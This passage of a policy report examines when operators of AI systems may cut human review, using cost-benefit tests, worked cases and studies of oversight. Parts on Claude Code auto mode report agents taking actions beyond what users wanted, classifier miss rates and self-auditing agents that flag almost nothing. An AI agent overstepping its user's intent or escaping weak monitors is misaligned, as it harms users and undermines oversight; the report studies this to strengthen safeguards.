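Budget decisions can matter as much as recruitment. In 2017 the United Nations committee considered the case of a couple in Madrid who, after an eviction and ten days in a shelter, slept in their car for four days with their two small children. Spain argued that Madrid's housing institute received about 8,000 requests for public housing a year and had only about 260 homes to allocate. But in 2013 the institute had sold 2,935 houses and other properties to a private company for €201 million to balance its budget. The Committee upheld the family's complaint, finding that Spain had not explained why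 it needed to reduce the housing stock when demand was rising. The shortage was real, but the sale had contributed to it. An AI operator that cites a shortage of reviewers after selling, cutting or reassigning its review team should likewise expect to be asked why it needed to do so.

The operator should also list the alternatives it tried. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical hazards, had site operators ask themselves "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The AI operator should answer the second question for each alternative with a price or a test result.

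The list should always include using the AI system on fewer cases, borrowing reviewers from another team, and asking the provider for help. The review body adds any obvious option that is missing. If the operator can't pay for full protection, it should look for a cheaper form, much as the Committee expects even governments in severe difficulty to protect vulnerable people through low-cost programmes. This step fails if the operator fills the list with absurd options, such as having a judge read every file, to make dropping review look like the only sensible choice.

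### Testing the figures

Error rates, catch rates and the harm from each error are all estimates, so the operator has to recalculate its result with other plausible values. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the employer has already used the most cautious value for such an input, its cost-to-benefit ratio should exceed the threshold by at least that factor before an inspector finds its argument compelling.

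When harmful errors made up 0.05% of the benefits office's decisions, full review cost 8.9 times the harm it prevented. With threefold uncertainty, the true ratio could be just under 3. The case for dropping review therefore holds if the threshold for gross disproportion is 2, but fails if it is 3.

The operator should also vary several figures together. If errors are twice as common and twice as harmful as it estimated, the ratio drops from 8.9 to 2.2. An operator can choose narrow ranges to protect the answer it wants, so the review body should set the ranges itself or ask for the evidence behind them.

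Finally, the operator says who would save money if the safeguard were removed and who would be harmed. It should break down the expected errors by group, such as people who speak another language or have a disability. The review body compares this with past complaints and talks to some of the people affected. An operator can get this step wrong by reporting only its own risk of lawsuits and bad publicity.

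Favourable figures alone don't justify removing a safeguard. HSE says a cost-benefit analysis can't justify an intolerable risk or "what is evidently poor engineering". If an AI system loses one uploaded document in five, the operator should repair it, even if the estimated cost of the losses is low.

The review body then chooses one of four outcomes:

- Refuse: the safeguard stays as it is.
- Redesign: the operator changes the safeguard or uses the AI system on fewer cases, so that people keep about the same protection.
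- Temporary exception: the operator may go without the safeguard for a fixed period while it arranges to restore it.
- Approve the change: the operator may drop the safeguard permanently.

The benefits office could get approval to stop reviewing decisions other than refusals, as long as no law requires that review. Reviewing those decisions cost 40 times as much as the harm it prevented. The three invented requests below are harder to judge.

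### A clinic that cannot recruit a radiologist

A rural clinic takes 300 chest X-rays a month. An AI system reads them, and a radiologist must confirm each reading before the patient gets a result. The radiologist retired eight months ago, and the clinic asks to release the AI readings without a replacement.

The clinic advertised for the whole eight months at 10% above the local rate. Two people applied and both withdrew. The salary is still in the budget, so the problem is recruitment rather than money, and the clinic could spend the salary on remote readings. It asked four remote services. One can read 120 of the 300 monthly X-rays now, and all of them starting in six months. A city hospital can read the other 180, but takes three weeks.

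If the clinic used the AI system only on the 120 X-rays the remote service can check, the other patients would wait three weeks for a reading, and some of them will have pneumonia or cancer. The clinic could give those patients the AI reading and a family doctor's opinion on the same day, and still send the X-ray to the hospital. When the clinic ran the system on last year's X-rays, it missed 5 of the 90 serious problems the radiologist had found. The hospital would probably find most such cases three weeks later, as it would without the AI system. The main danger is that a patient who hears that her lungs look clear will ignore a worsening cough, so the clinic must tell her the result is provisional. The test should also have counted false alarms, because these could lead to treatment patients don't need.

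A US federal rule, reproduced by FindLaw, allows the government to waive a registered-nurse requirement for rural nursing homes where the local supply of nursing-home care is insufficient, but only on documented findings. When the US health department (HHS, 2025) repealed the 2024 staffing minimums, it argued that they had burdened rural facilities and jeopardised access to care. The department was defending its own decision, but a strict rule can clearly jeopardise access if it closes the only service nearby.

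The outcome is a temporary exception for six months, until the remote service can read every X-ray.

### An insurer that dismissed its reviewers

A health insurer bought an AI system to assess claims and dismissed all 25 of its case reviewers. Five months later, the insurer asked for permission to issue AI-recommended denials without review, because it had nobody to check them.

The insurer puts the cost of review at $150,000 a month, which is what the old team cost. But that team also checked approvals, and this request concerns only 1,500 denials a month. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take 500 hours and cost $22,500 at $45 an hour. Dismissing the team saves the insurer $90,000 a month after it pays $60,000 for the AI system, so reviewing the denials would use a quarter of the savings.

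The insurer also says it tried to recruit, but its advertisement offered 20% less than it used to pay, which would fail the nursing-home test. Its list of alternatives doesn't mention contractors or rehiring dismissed staff. Patients would go without treatment or pay for it themselves, while the insurer would save money on every wrong denial that nobody appealed.

The insurer may reply that the old reviewers caught very little. If it didn't measure their catch rate before dismissing them, it can no longer test them to check that claim.

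The decision is to refuse the insurer's request. The insurer really has no reviewers today, so it will need time to hire them. Until then, it can pay any claims it can't review by the deadline, so that it bears the cost of the shortage it created.

### An agency whose budget the legislature cut

A state agency uses an AI system to recommend how many hours of home care disabled people should receive. Reviewing its 6,000 monthly decisions at ten minutes each takes 1,000 hours, but after a budget cut the agency has only 600 hours a month for review. It asks to stop reviewing altogether and move the remaining reviewers to its telephone lines.

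The budget papers show that the legislature cut the agency's money by 10%, while the agency cut review by 40%. The director explains that review took the larger cut because most of the budget pays for care, which the law does not allow her to reduce. The review body checks this and finds that she had few other places to cut. She did not choose most of the shortage, although moving the last 600 hours to the telephones would be her decision.

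The legislature and the agency are also parts of the same state. In the Madrid case, the Committee held Spain responsible for a housing failure to which regional authorities had contributed. By the same reasoning, the state remains responsible even if the cut excuses the director.

The agency's records show that nearly all harmful errors occur in decisions to refuse or reduce care. The agency makes 1,500 such decisions a month, and reviewing them all takes 250 hours. The remaining 350 hours are enough to check 2,100 of the other 4,500 decisions, chosen at random. If harmful errors were spread evenly across all decisions, this plan would leave too many people unprotected, and the agency would have to use the AI system on fewer cases.

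The outcome is a redesign. The agency should also tell the legislature that the missing 400 hours would cost $16,000 a month at $40 an hour, and explain which errors those hours would probably prevent.

### When the examination costs too much

For a small operator, completing all seven steps could cost more than the safeguard. For example, a village charity that spends two hours a week checking AI-drafted thank-you letters should be able to stop without first paying for an economic analysis.

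HSE matches the depth of the analysis to the risk. A simple comparison of costs and benefits may be enough for many decisions, but an employer needs a more rigorous case if the risk is higher or the possible consequences are severe. The charity could cover all seven steps on one page, because the worst likely result is that it thanks a donor for the wrong amount. If it used AI to decide who gets a bed in its night shelter, it should submit the full evidence, even though the charity would be the same size.

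A rough calculation can also settle easy cases. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Multiplying the chance by the years and by HSE's 2003 values for deaths and injuries gives an expected harm of £9,283. If that figure is multiplied by a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk. A £5,000 measure that removed it would clearly be worth having and a £1 million one would not, so only proposals near £93,000 would need closer study.

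This approach can become circular, because an operator needs some idea of the risk before it knows how much proof to supply. The review body can start with the worst plausible outcome, because describing it is easier than estimating its probability. If someone could lose a home, medical treatment or their liberty, a single page isn't enough. Small operators can still share some of the work. If ten rural clinics use the same AI system and have similar patients and equipment, they could submit one set of test results, but each would have to explain its own staff vacancy.

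## Getting the same protection from fewer reviewer hours

The benefits office needs 2,000 hours to review every decision and has 1,200. Before it asks to drop any review, it should find out how many harmful errors it could catch with the hours it has. It can sort cases by risk, check a random sample, run an automated check first, make decisions reversible or delay when they take effect, or limit how many cases the AI system handles. Each method can fail, sometimes in ways the office won't notice.

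### Sorting cases by risk

Under full review, reviewers spend six minutes on every file. If harmful errors cluster in certain files, reviewers can spend longer on those and less on the rest. To do this, the office scores each decision for risk, based for example on whether it is a refusal and how often similar decisions have been wrong, and reviewers start with the highest scores.

Suppose the riskiest 4,000 decisions contain 280 of the month's 400 harmful errors. Reviewers spend 12 minutes on each of these files and catch 80% of the errors. They use the remaining 400 hours to read a random 4,000 of the other 16,000 files for six minutes each, and catch 60% of the errors in them. The last column of the table shows the results if the scores are poor and the riskiest group contains only 160 errors.

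| Files | Minutes each | Hours | Errors caught, good scores | Errors caught, poor scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Riskiest 4,000 | 12 | 800 | 224 of 280 | 128 of 160 |
| Random 4,000 of the rest | 6 | 400 | 18 of 30 | 36 of 60 |
| Remaining 12,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 180 |
| Total | | 1,200 | 242 of 400 | 164 of 400 |

With good scores, the office catches 242 errors, about the same as the 240 from full review, and saves 800 hours. With poor scores, it catches 164, only slightly more than the 144 it would catch by reading 12,000 randomly chosen files for six minutes each.

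If the riskiest group holds h errors, the scheme catches

0.8h + 0.25 × 0.6 × (400 − h) = 60 + 0.65h

Matching full review requires h to be at least 277, which means the riskiest fifth of the files must hold about 69% of the errors. If h is below about 130, the office would do better to pick files at random.

The total also depends on the 80% catch rate. If the extra six minutes make no difference and reviewers still catch only 60%, the total falls to 186 errors, even with good risk scores. The office has to measure both its risk scores and its catch rates, for instance with seeded errors, before it relies on this arithmetic.

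An AI system can be confident and wrong, so its own confidence in an answer can be a poor risk score. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which AI answers to financial questions a person should check. With enough reviewers for 20% of the answers, methods based on the model's output caught 7–25% of its confident errors, while picking answers at random would catch about 20%. Methods that used the model's internal calculations caught 26–40%, but an operator that rents a model from a provider often can't see those calculations.

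*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes that reviewers prioritize decisions by the risk of error, how much damage an error would do, whether a reviewer can correct it, and how long the review takes. Suppose one decision has a 10% chance of an error that costs the applicant $100, and another has a 4% chance of an error that costs $1,500. The expected harm is $10 for the first and $60 for the second, so the second should be reviewed first, even though it is less likely to be wrong, unless it takes more than six times as long to check. In the paper's benchmark, this ranking and a ranking by risk of error alone were nearly tied on one measure when reviewers could check 20% of the outputs. The paper's ranking did better on another measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix.

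Even good scores change who gets protection. Under full review, a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a harmful error in any applicant's file. Under the scheme, the chance is 80% in the riskiest group and 15% for everyone else. If the office builds its scores from past appeals, people who rarely appeal will tend to get low scores. Reviewers will then seldom open their files, so the office won't learn that the scores are wrong.

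### Sampling at random

The random sample can reveal that problem. If reviewers find 18 errors in a quarter of the lower-risk files and catch 60% of the errors they see, the office can estimate that those files hold 18 / 0.6 / 0.25 = 120 errors. If they find 36, the estimate is 240 and the risk scores are missing far too many errors. With 120 errors, a month's count could range from about 10 to 27 by chance, so the office may need a second month to be sure.

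Even with good scores, sampling does not help the people affected by the 90 harmful errors that remain in the unread files. Reviewers prevent the 18 errors they find in the sample only if they read it before letters go out. If they read it a month later, those 18 people have already gone without money. The office can repay them, but it should count 224 errors as prevented, not 242.

The office can check some types of payment more heavily than others. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) considers a firm that uses AI for many tasks and doesn't know in advance where the AI is reliable. The number of human checks a task needs depends on how much uncertainty remains after the firm has made the best use of the AI's predictions, and the firm can learn this as results arrive. The benefits office could start with equal samples of housing, disability and child payments, then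 move hours to whichever type still has unexpected results. It should keep a minimum sample of each, because a new form or a model update can make the AI unreliable on payments it used to handle well.

### How much review a particular system needs

Some AI systems give better warning of their own errors than others, so two equally accurate systems can need different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a method for measuring this. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), looks for the cheapest review arrangement that reaches a chosen level of reliability.

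The evaluator first runs the AI system on cases with known answers and records how confident it was in each. Using half of the cases, the evaluator picks a confidence threshold. The operator would accept answers above the threshold without review and send the rest to a person. The expected reliability is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × r

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and r is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The evaluator chooses the threshold that needs the least review while beating the target by five percentage points.

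The evaluator then fixes the threshold and tests it on the other half of the cases. The arrangement passes only if the lower end of the confidence range for R reaches the target. Across the range of targets, 95% of thresholds passed this test with the five-point margin, but only 46% passed without it. An operator that chooses a threshold and tests it on the same cases will therefore tend to promise too much.

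Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 but 29.6% for Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. If the same gap held at the benefits office, choosing the better system would save 1,920 reviews a month, or 192 hours at six minutes each. An operator that can't afford review should check whether another AI system would need less.

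Two other results show how easily an operator could choose too little review. GLM-5.2 seemed to need review in only 10.9% of cases, with an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but the lower end of that estimate's range was 72.5%, so it failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, too few to separate good answers from bad, and it passed only when people reviewed every case.

The main weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases in this experiment, and the calculation simply assumes that 90% of reviewed cases end up right. If Sonnet 5 was about as accurate on both halves of the cases, reviewers would have to correct roughly four in five of the wrong answers sent to them without making any right answers wrong. Chatrath and colleagues report the lowest success rate at which each arrangement would pass, 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. For Sonnet 5, reviewers would reach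 that rate by correcting about two in five wrong answers, close to the 39% catch rate in the programming experiment described earlier.

A target of 76% also allows nearly a quarter of the results to be wrong, which no benefits office should tolerate. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence for comparing AI systems than for cutting review to 30%.

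### Automated first checks

An automated first check screens every case, clears those that seem harmless and stops or escalates the rest. It makes the most sense where people face so many requests that they approve them out of habit, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, used to ask users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The figure had risen to 97% by the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, but users rejected 39% of plans when the agent presented a whole plan for approval. Users seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make.

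Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action. Low-risk actions such as reading a file skip the classifier. A fast filter examines the rest and leans towards blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to return to the user.

The slower check makes the tool less annoying but less safe. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full system blocked 0.4%. On a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, adding the slower check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few examples, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. An operator with reviewers to spare could have them reconsider the filter's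 alarms instead, but they would have to review about 850 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless actions.

Anthropic later compared the classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

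This is good evidence that people who approve commands all day provide little protection. It is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers had little to lose and were working on code that wasn't theirs. Anthropic also sells the product. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. However, users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work.

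The published miss rates also don't form a trend, because they come from different kinds of cases. The 17% comes from real mistakes by agents, and the 11% implied by the tester study comes from planted commands. The later 7% comes from artificial attacks, measured after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier against some of them. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

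A benefits office would find such a check harder to build. While a command that deletes a database looks dangerous by itself, a wrong refusal can look just like a correct one until someone compares it with the payslips. The check would have to read those too.

The check should also be separate from the system it reviews. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated AI agents that allocate scarce resources under five policies. An agent that audited its own decisions flagged well under 1% of them, while a separate auditing agent flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy. Some of those flags may be wrong, but a check that flags almost nothing can't replace a reviewer.

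### Making decisions reversible or delayed

If the office can undo a decision before it hurts anyone, it has less need to check every decision in advance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website where AI agents can propose changes but can't write to the live database or publish a page, so a bad proposal does no damage while it waits for approval. The benefits office could likewise send a "proposed decision" and keep paying for two weeks while the applicant checks it.

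Delay can cost more than review, though. Suppose 500 of the month's decisions stop an existing payment and 40 of those are wrong, each costing the recipient $1,500. Continuing payments for two more weeks, at a total of $300 a person, would cost the office $138,000 for the 460 people who no longer qualify. If half of the 40 object in time, the delay prevents $30,000 of harm. If reviewers instead spent 12 minutes on each of the 500 files, the review would cost $4,000 and, at an 80% catch rate, prevent $48,000 of harm. Delay suits decisions where waiting costs little, such as recovering an old overpayment, but it still depends on people noticing the mistake and replying.

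Reversing an AI agent's action can mean restoring the agent to an earlier saved state. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs they studied. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent also doesn't recall a payment it has already sent, and some current systems may send the payment twice. An operator that calls its system reversible should therefore show that it can reverse the effects outside the system soon enough to matter to the people affected.

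Someone must also have the power to intervene. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that reviewers be able to stop an agent, pause its work, withdraw its access to tools and roll back actions that have not yet taken effect. Their report, which Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the country's industry department, covers organisations that run several AI agents together.

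### Limiting volume to what reviewers can handle

The most reliable method is to give the AI system no more work than reviewers can check, as Naito's capacity condition requires. Reid and colleagues turn this into a rule in which the operator sets the largest load each reviewer can sustain at each level of risk, then tracks how long requests wait, how quickly reviewers approve them and how many seeded errors they catch. If the load exceeds capacity, the system must "introduce latency, pause low-priority agents, or add reviewers". These options do not include approving the excess without review, although the report does let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions.

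Introducing latency means making work wait, which helps only if the overload is temporary. Suppose an office can review 12,000 decisions a month and usually receives 11,000. If 14,000 arrive one month, 2,000 are left waiting, and the office clears them over the next two months. If 14,000 arrive every month, the queue keeps growing, and the office has to hire reviewers or give the AI system fewer cases.

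The effect of pausing low-priority agents depends on how the operator ranks them. An insurer might rank its agents by how much money they save and pause the one that approves claims before the one that refuses them. The review body should ask for a ranking based on how much harm each delay would cause.

*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* reports a simulation in which overload sharply reduced the share of cases the auditing agent reached but barely affected its judgment on the cases it did see. Putting the riskiest cases first recovered some of the lost coverage without adding capacity. Human reviewers would probably do worse under overload, because they also miss more when they hurry. According to the paper, a system with this coverage gap can look exactly like a working one from the outside.

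The same thing could happen at the benefits office. Suppose its workload rises from 20,000 to 30,000 decisions a month, with the same staff and error rate. The riskiest fifth is now 6,000 files, which take all 1,200 hours at 12 minutes each. If the risk scores are still good, reviewers catch 336 of 600 harmful errors, or 56%, down only slightly from 60.5%. But the number they miss rises from 158 to 264, and no hours remain for the random sample that would show if the scores had failed. The office should therefore set its limit at the workload above which it would have to cut the sample, which here is 20,000 decisions a month.

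### When a safeguard gets cheaper

An operator's cost argument for removing a safeguard may stop holding within a year if the safeguard becomes cheaper to run. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced filters that screen users' requests and an AI model's answers for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. These filters raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic says the next generation adds about 1%.

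Most of the saving comes from examining only suspicious conversations in depth. A small program screens all traffic by reusing calculations the AI model has already made, and it sends suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more computation. Because an alarm leads to a closer look rather than a refusal, more false alarms are acceptable at this first stage. The new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use, while the old one had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in tests.

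An intermediate design cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the final system needs one-fortieth as much computing as that design. These are the company's own figures, and it measured the 23.7% and the 1% on different Claude models, so the comparison is approximate.

A fall of this size can reverse a decision about proportionality. Suppose an operator spends $10,000 a month on computing and a classifier prevents $1,000 of harm. At 23.7% of that spending, the classifier costs $2,370, or 2.4 times the harm it prevents, and the operator could leave it out under a gross disproportion factor of 2. At 1%, it costs $100, and the operator would have to use it under any of the factors.

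Auto mode also became cheaper. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the mode might slightly increase costs and the use of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on several plans for the tokens the classifier uses. Users probably save more in time than in money, since they no longer have to answer most of the prompts.

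Neither change makes it cheaper for a person to read a benefits file. A review body that lets an operator drop a safeguard because of its cost should still record the price used in that decision, and the operator should check the price again whenever it renews its AI contract or changes models. When harmful errors made up 0.05% of the benefits office's decisions, full review cost $80,000 a month and prevented $9,000 of harm. With a factor of 2, the office would have to restore the protection once it cost $18,000 a month or less, whether it came from people or from an automated check that catches as many of the same errors.

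## Showing that less human review is as safe

An operator short of case reviewers can try to show that people would be about as well protected with less review. Medicine's standard method for testing this kind of claim is the non-inferiority trial. Researchers use it when a new treatment is cheaper or easier than the old one, to find out whether patients would be much worse off if they switched.

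### The margin and who sets it

Before the trial starts, someone chooses a margin, which is the largest increase in harm that would be acceptable in return for the saving. The researchers then randomly assign cases to the old or the new arrangement and compare the harm in the two groups. The new arrangement passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase in harm lies below the margin.

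Suppose the invented benefits office wants to replace full review with sorting by risk. It randomly assigns 10,000 decisions to each method, and experts then recheck all of them. Harmful errors get past full review in 80 cases and past the sorting scheme in 85. The difference is 0.05 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.3. The scheme passes if the margin is 0.5 points but fails if it is 0.2. At 20,000 decisions a month, an increase of 0.3 points would mean 60 more people harmed.

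Passing therefore means "not worse by more than we agreed", which is weaker than "as safe" but much stronger than finding no significant difference. With only 100 decisions in each group, the office would expect about one harmful error in each, and would almost certainly find no significant difference even if one method were twice as dangerous.

A wide margin makes the trial easier to pass and cheaper to run. If the two methods were equally good, the office would need about 6,700 decisions in each group for a 90% chance of passing with a margin of 0.5 points, but about 42,000 with a margin of 0.2 points. Because the operator has an interest in a wide margin, the review body should set it before anyone sees results and after hearing from people who would bear the errors. The margin is easier to debate when it is stated as a number of people, such as the 100 more harmed applicants a month that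 a margin of 0.5 points would allow.

The margin also has to be much smaller than the benefit of the existing safeguard. In this office, full review reduces harmful errors from 2% of decisions to 0.8%, so a margin of 1.2 points would let the office pass with no review at all. A series of smaller cuts, each passing its own trial, can also erase the benefit. Three cuts that each add 0.5 points would raise the error rate to 2.3%, leaving applicants worse off than with no review. Each new proposal should therefore be compared with the original full review, not with the last reduced version.

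Careless reviewers can also spoil the comparison. If reviewers in the full-review group skim their files, both groups will miss many errors, and reduced review will look as safe as full review. Planting errors in the full-review group's files would show whether that group was a fair standard.

The trial requires rechecking 20,000 files at six minutes each, which takes 2,000 hours, as much as a month of full review. The sorting scheme would save 800 hours a month, so the office would make up that time in two and a half months, provided it could borrow the experts.

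### What a clean pilot proves

Operators will more often offer a small pilot in which nothing went wrong. The rule of three gives the most that such a pilot can prove. If n independent cases contain no harmful errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/n.

The rule follows from asking how high the error rate p could be before a clean run became surprising. The chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives

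(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 clean cases. If one harmful error turns up, it needs about 4,700 cases in all.

A case counts as clean only if the people checking the pilot would have noticed an error. If they catch 60% of errors, the bound rises to 3/(0.6n), and the operator needs 5,000 cases instead of 3,000. The cases must also be independent. If 3,000 applicants all sent payslips from the same employer, the pilot has mostly tested whether the AI system can read one kind of payslip.

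Severe harms are usually rare, so a small pilot can't measure how often they happen. Suppose 1 decision in 100,000 wrongly causes someone to lose their home. Showing that the rate is no higher than that would take 300,000 decisions without such an error, which is as many as the benefits office issues in 15 months. The office could instead count a more common error that leads to the severe one, such as wrongly refusing housing support. This helps only if the common error is usually what causes people to lose their homes.

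Evidence about one version of an AI model may not hold for the next. A small office with 200 decisions a month needs 15 months to collect 3,000 cases. If its provider replaces the model every six months, the office will never have more than 1,200 cases on one version, and the best bound it can reach is 0.25%. It could pool results with other offices that use the same version, or ask the provider to keep the old version running. Rerunning a fixed set of old files on each new version is cheaper and would expose a large change, but it would miss errors on kinds of cases not in the set.

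### Swedish mammograms

The best example of a staffing claim backed by evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Radiologists are under heavy pressure, and the researchers who tested an alternative cited workforce shortages as a reason to adopt it, according to ecancer.

In their Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening (HealthDay, 2026). In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

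ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that early results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. The reduction could not have gone much above half, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The trial therefore supports replacing the second reader in most cases, but it is not evidence for removing the first.

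*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result, on interval cancers, in January. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Some of these tumours were probably too small to see at the time of screening, but that should affect both groups equally. The measure suits a test of reduced review because it doesn't depend on the radiologists' opinion of their own work.

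The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support (about 82 women) and 1.76 with standard reading (about 93), so AI-supported screening met the trial's test of non-inferiority. The often repeated claim that AI cut interval cancers by 12% comes from this difference, which could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the counts, the true effect could be anywhere from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 19% more. A result like this passes with a margin of 20% but not with a margin of 10%, so the choice of margin mattered a great deal even with more than 100,000 women in the trial.

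Other results make it less likely that the women lost protection. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused illness. But AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the types that tend to be more aggressive with AI screening.

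Few operators could copy the whole design. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that women were assigned from April 2021 to December 2022, and the main result came almost five years after the first screening. Many AI products change several times in that period. A benefits office also has no equivalent of an interval cancer to reveal its mistakes, because a family that wrongly loses a payment may never come back. The office would have to pay for blind rechecks to find those mistakes.

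### One pilot in the cockpit

European rules require two pilots on large passenger aircraft. Airbus and Dassault asked EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, to consider letting one of them fly alone during cruise while the other rests, Travel Tomorrow reports. Airbus argued that crews could then organise their time in the cockpit better. Supporters of smaller crews also mention a pilot shortage and savings on pay and training, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*.

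EASA commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded in *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety.

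They found several things that a second pilot does and that existing equipment can't do as well:

- A fellow pilot notices subtle incapacitation after about 90 seconds on average, judging by an older simulation. No single instrument measures every form of it, and cabin crew who look in every 15 minutes may be too late.
- Two pilots check each other's decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone picked the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected this only after the resting pilot came back.
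- A second pilot who has been asleep can't help at once. Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, and after a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet a person may have only 15 seconds to put on an oxygen mask.
- The pilot flying can't leave the seat. The planned rest periods last about two and a half hours, while healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average.

Fatigue was also a problem. In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

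Some of the evidence favoured the manufacturers. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. The manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of the new systems meant to replace the second pilot. The study therefore does not establish how much more dangerous a lone pilot would be. That uncertainty was enough for a refusal under a rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the smaller crew.

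The economic argument was also doubtful. Rutten and colleagues expected costs for new equipment, procedures and training. They expected no savings unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, and they saw no sign of that happening. Dropping a human reviewer might not save a salary either, so when an operator assumes it will, a review body should check whether other rules would still require that person to be there.

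*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that in January 2025 EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. After the study, EASA said its rule-making would focus on using advanced cockpit technology with two pilots on board. Any later move to smaller crews would depend on evidence from those flights that the technology improves safety.

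An AI operator can follow the same order by running an automated check alongside its case reviewers before it removes any of them. The benefits office should save the automated verdict on each file before the reviewer opens it, so that the check isn't credited with the reviewer's corrections. The office can then count the errors that only the reviewer caught.

### Smaller crews in nuclear control rooms

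American nuclear plants must have a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift. A company that wants fewer can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for an exemption. *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005), usually known as NUREG-1791, sets out the NRC's procedure for judging these requests. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the guidance before the NRC published it.

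Under this procedure, the applicant analyses the work before deciding how many people it needs. It first describes how the plant will run, including in emergencies, and which tasks the automation will perform. It then analyses the tasks left to people and groups them into jobs. It bases its staffing plan on this analysis and must provide evidence, for instance from simulator tests, that real crews can carry the plan out. NRC staff examine each stage, so an applicant can't justify a crew of three just by saying it can't afford more.

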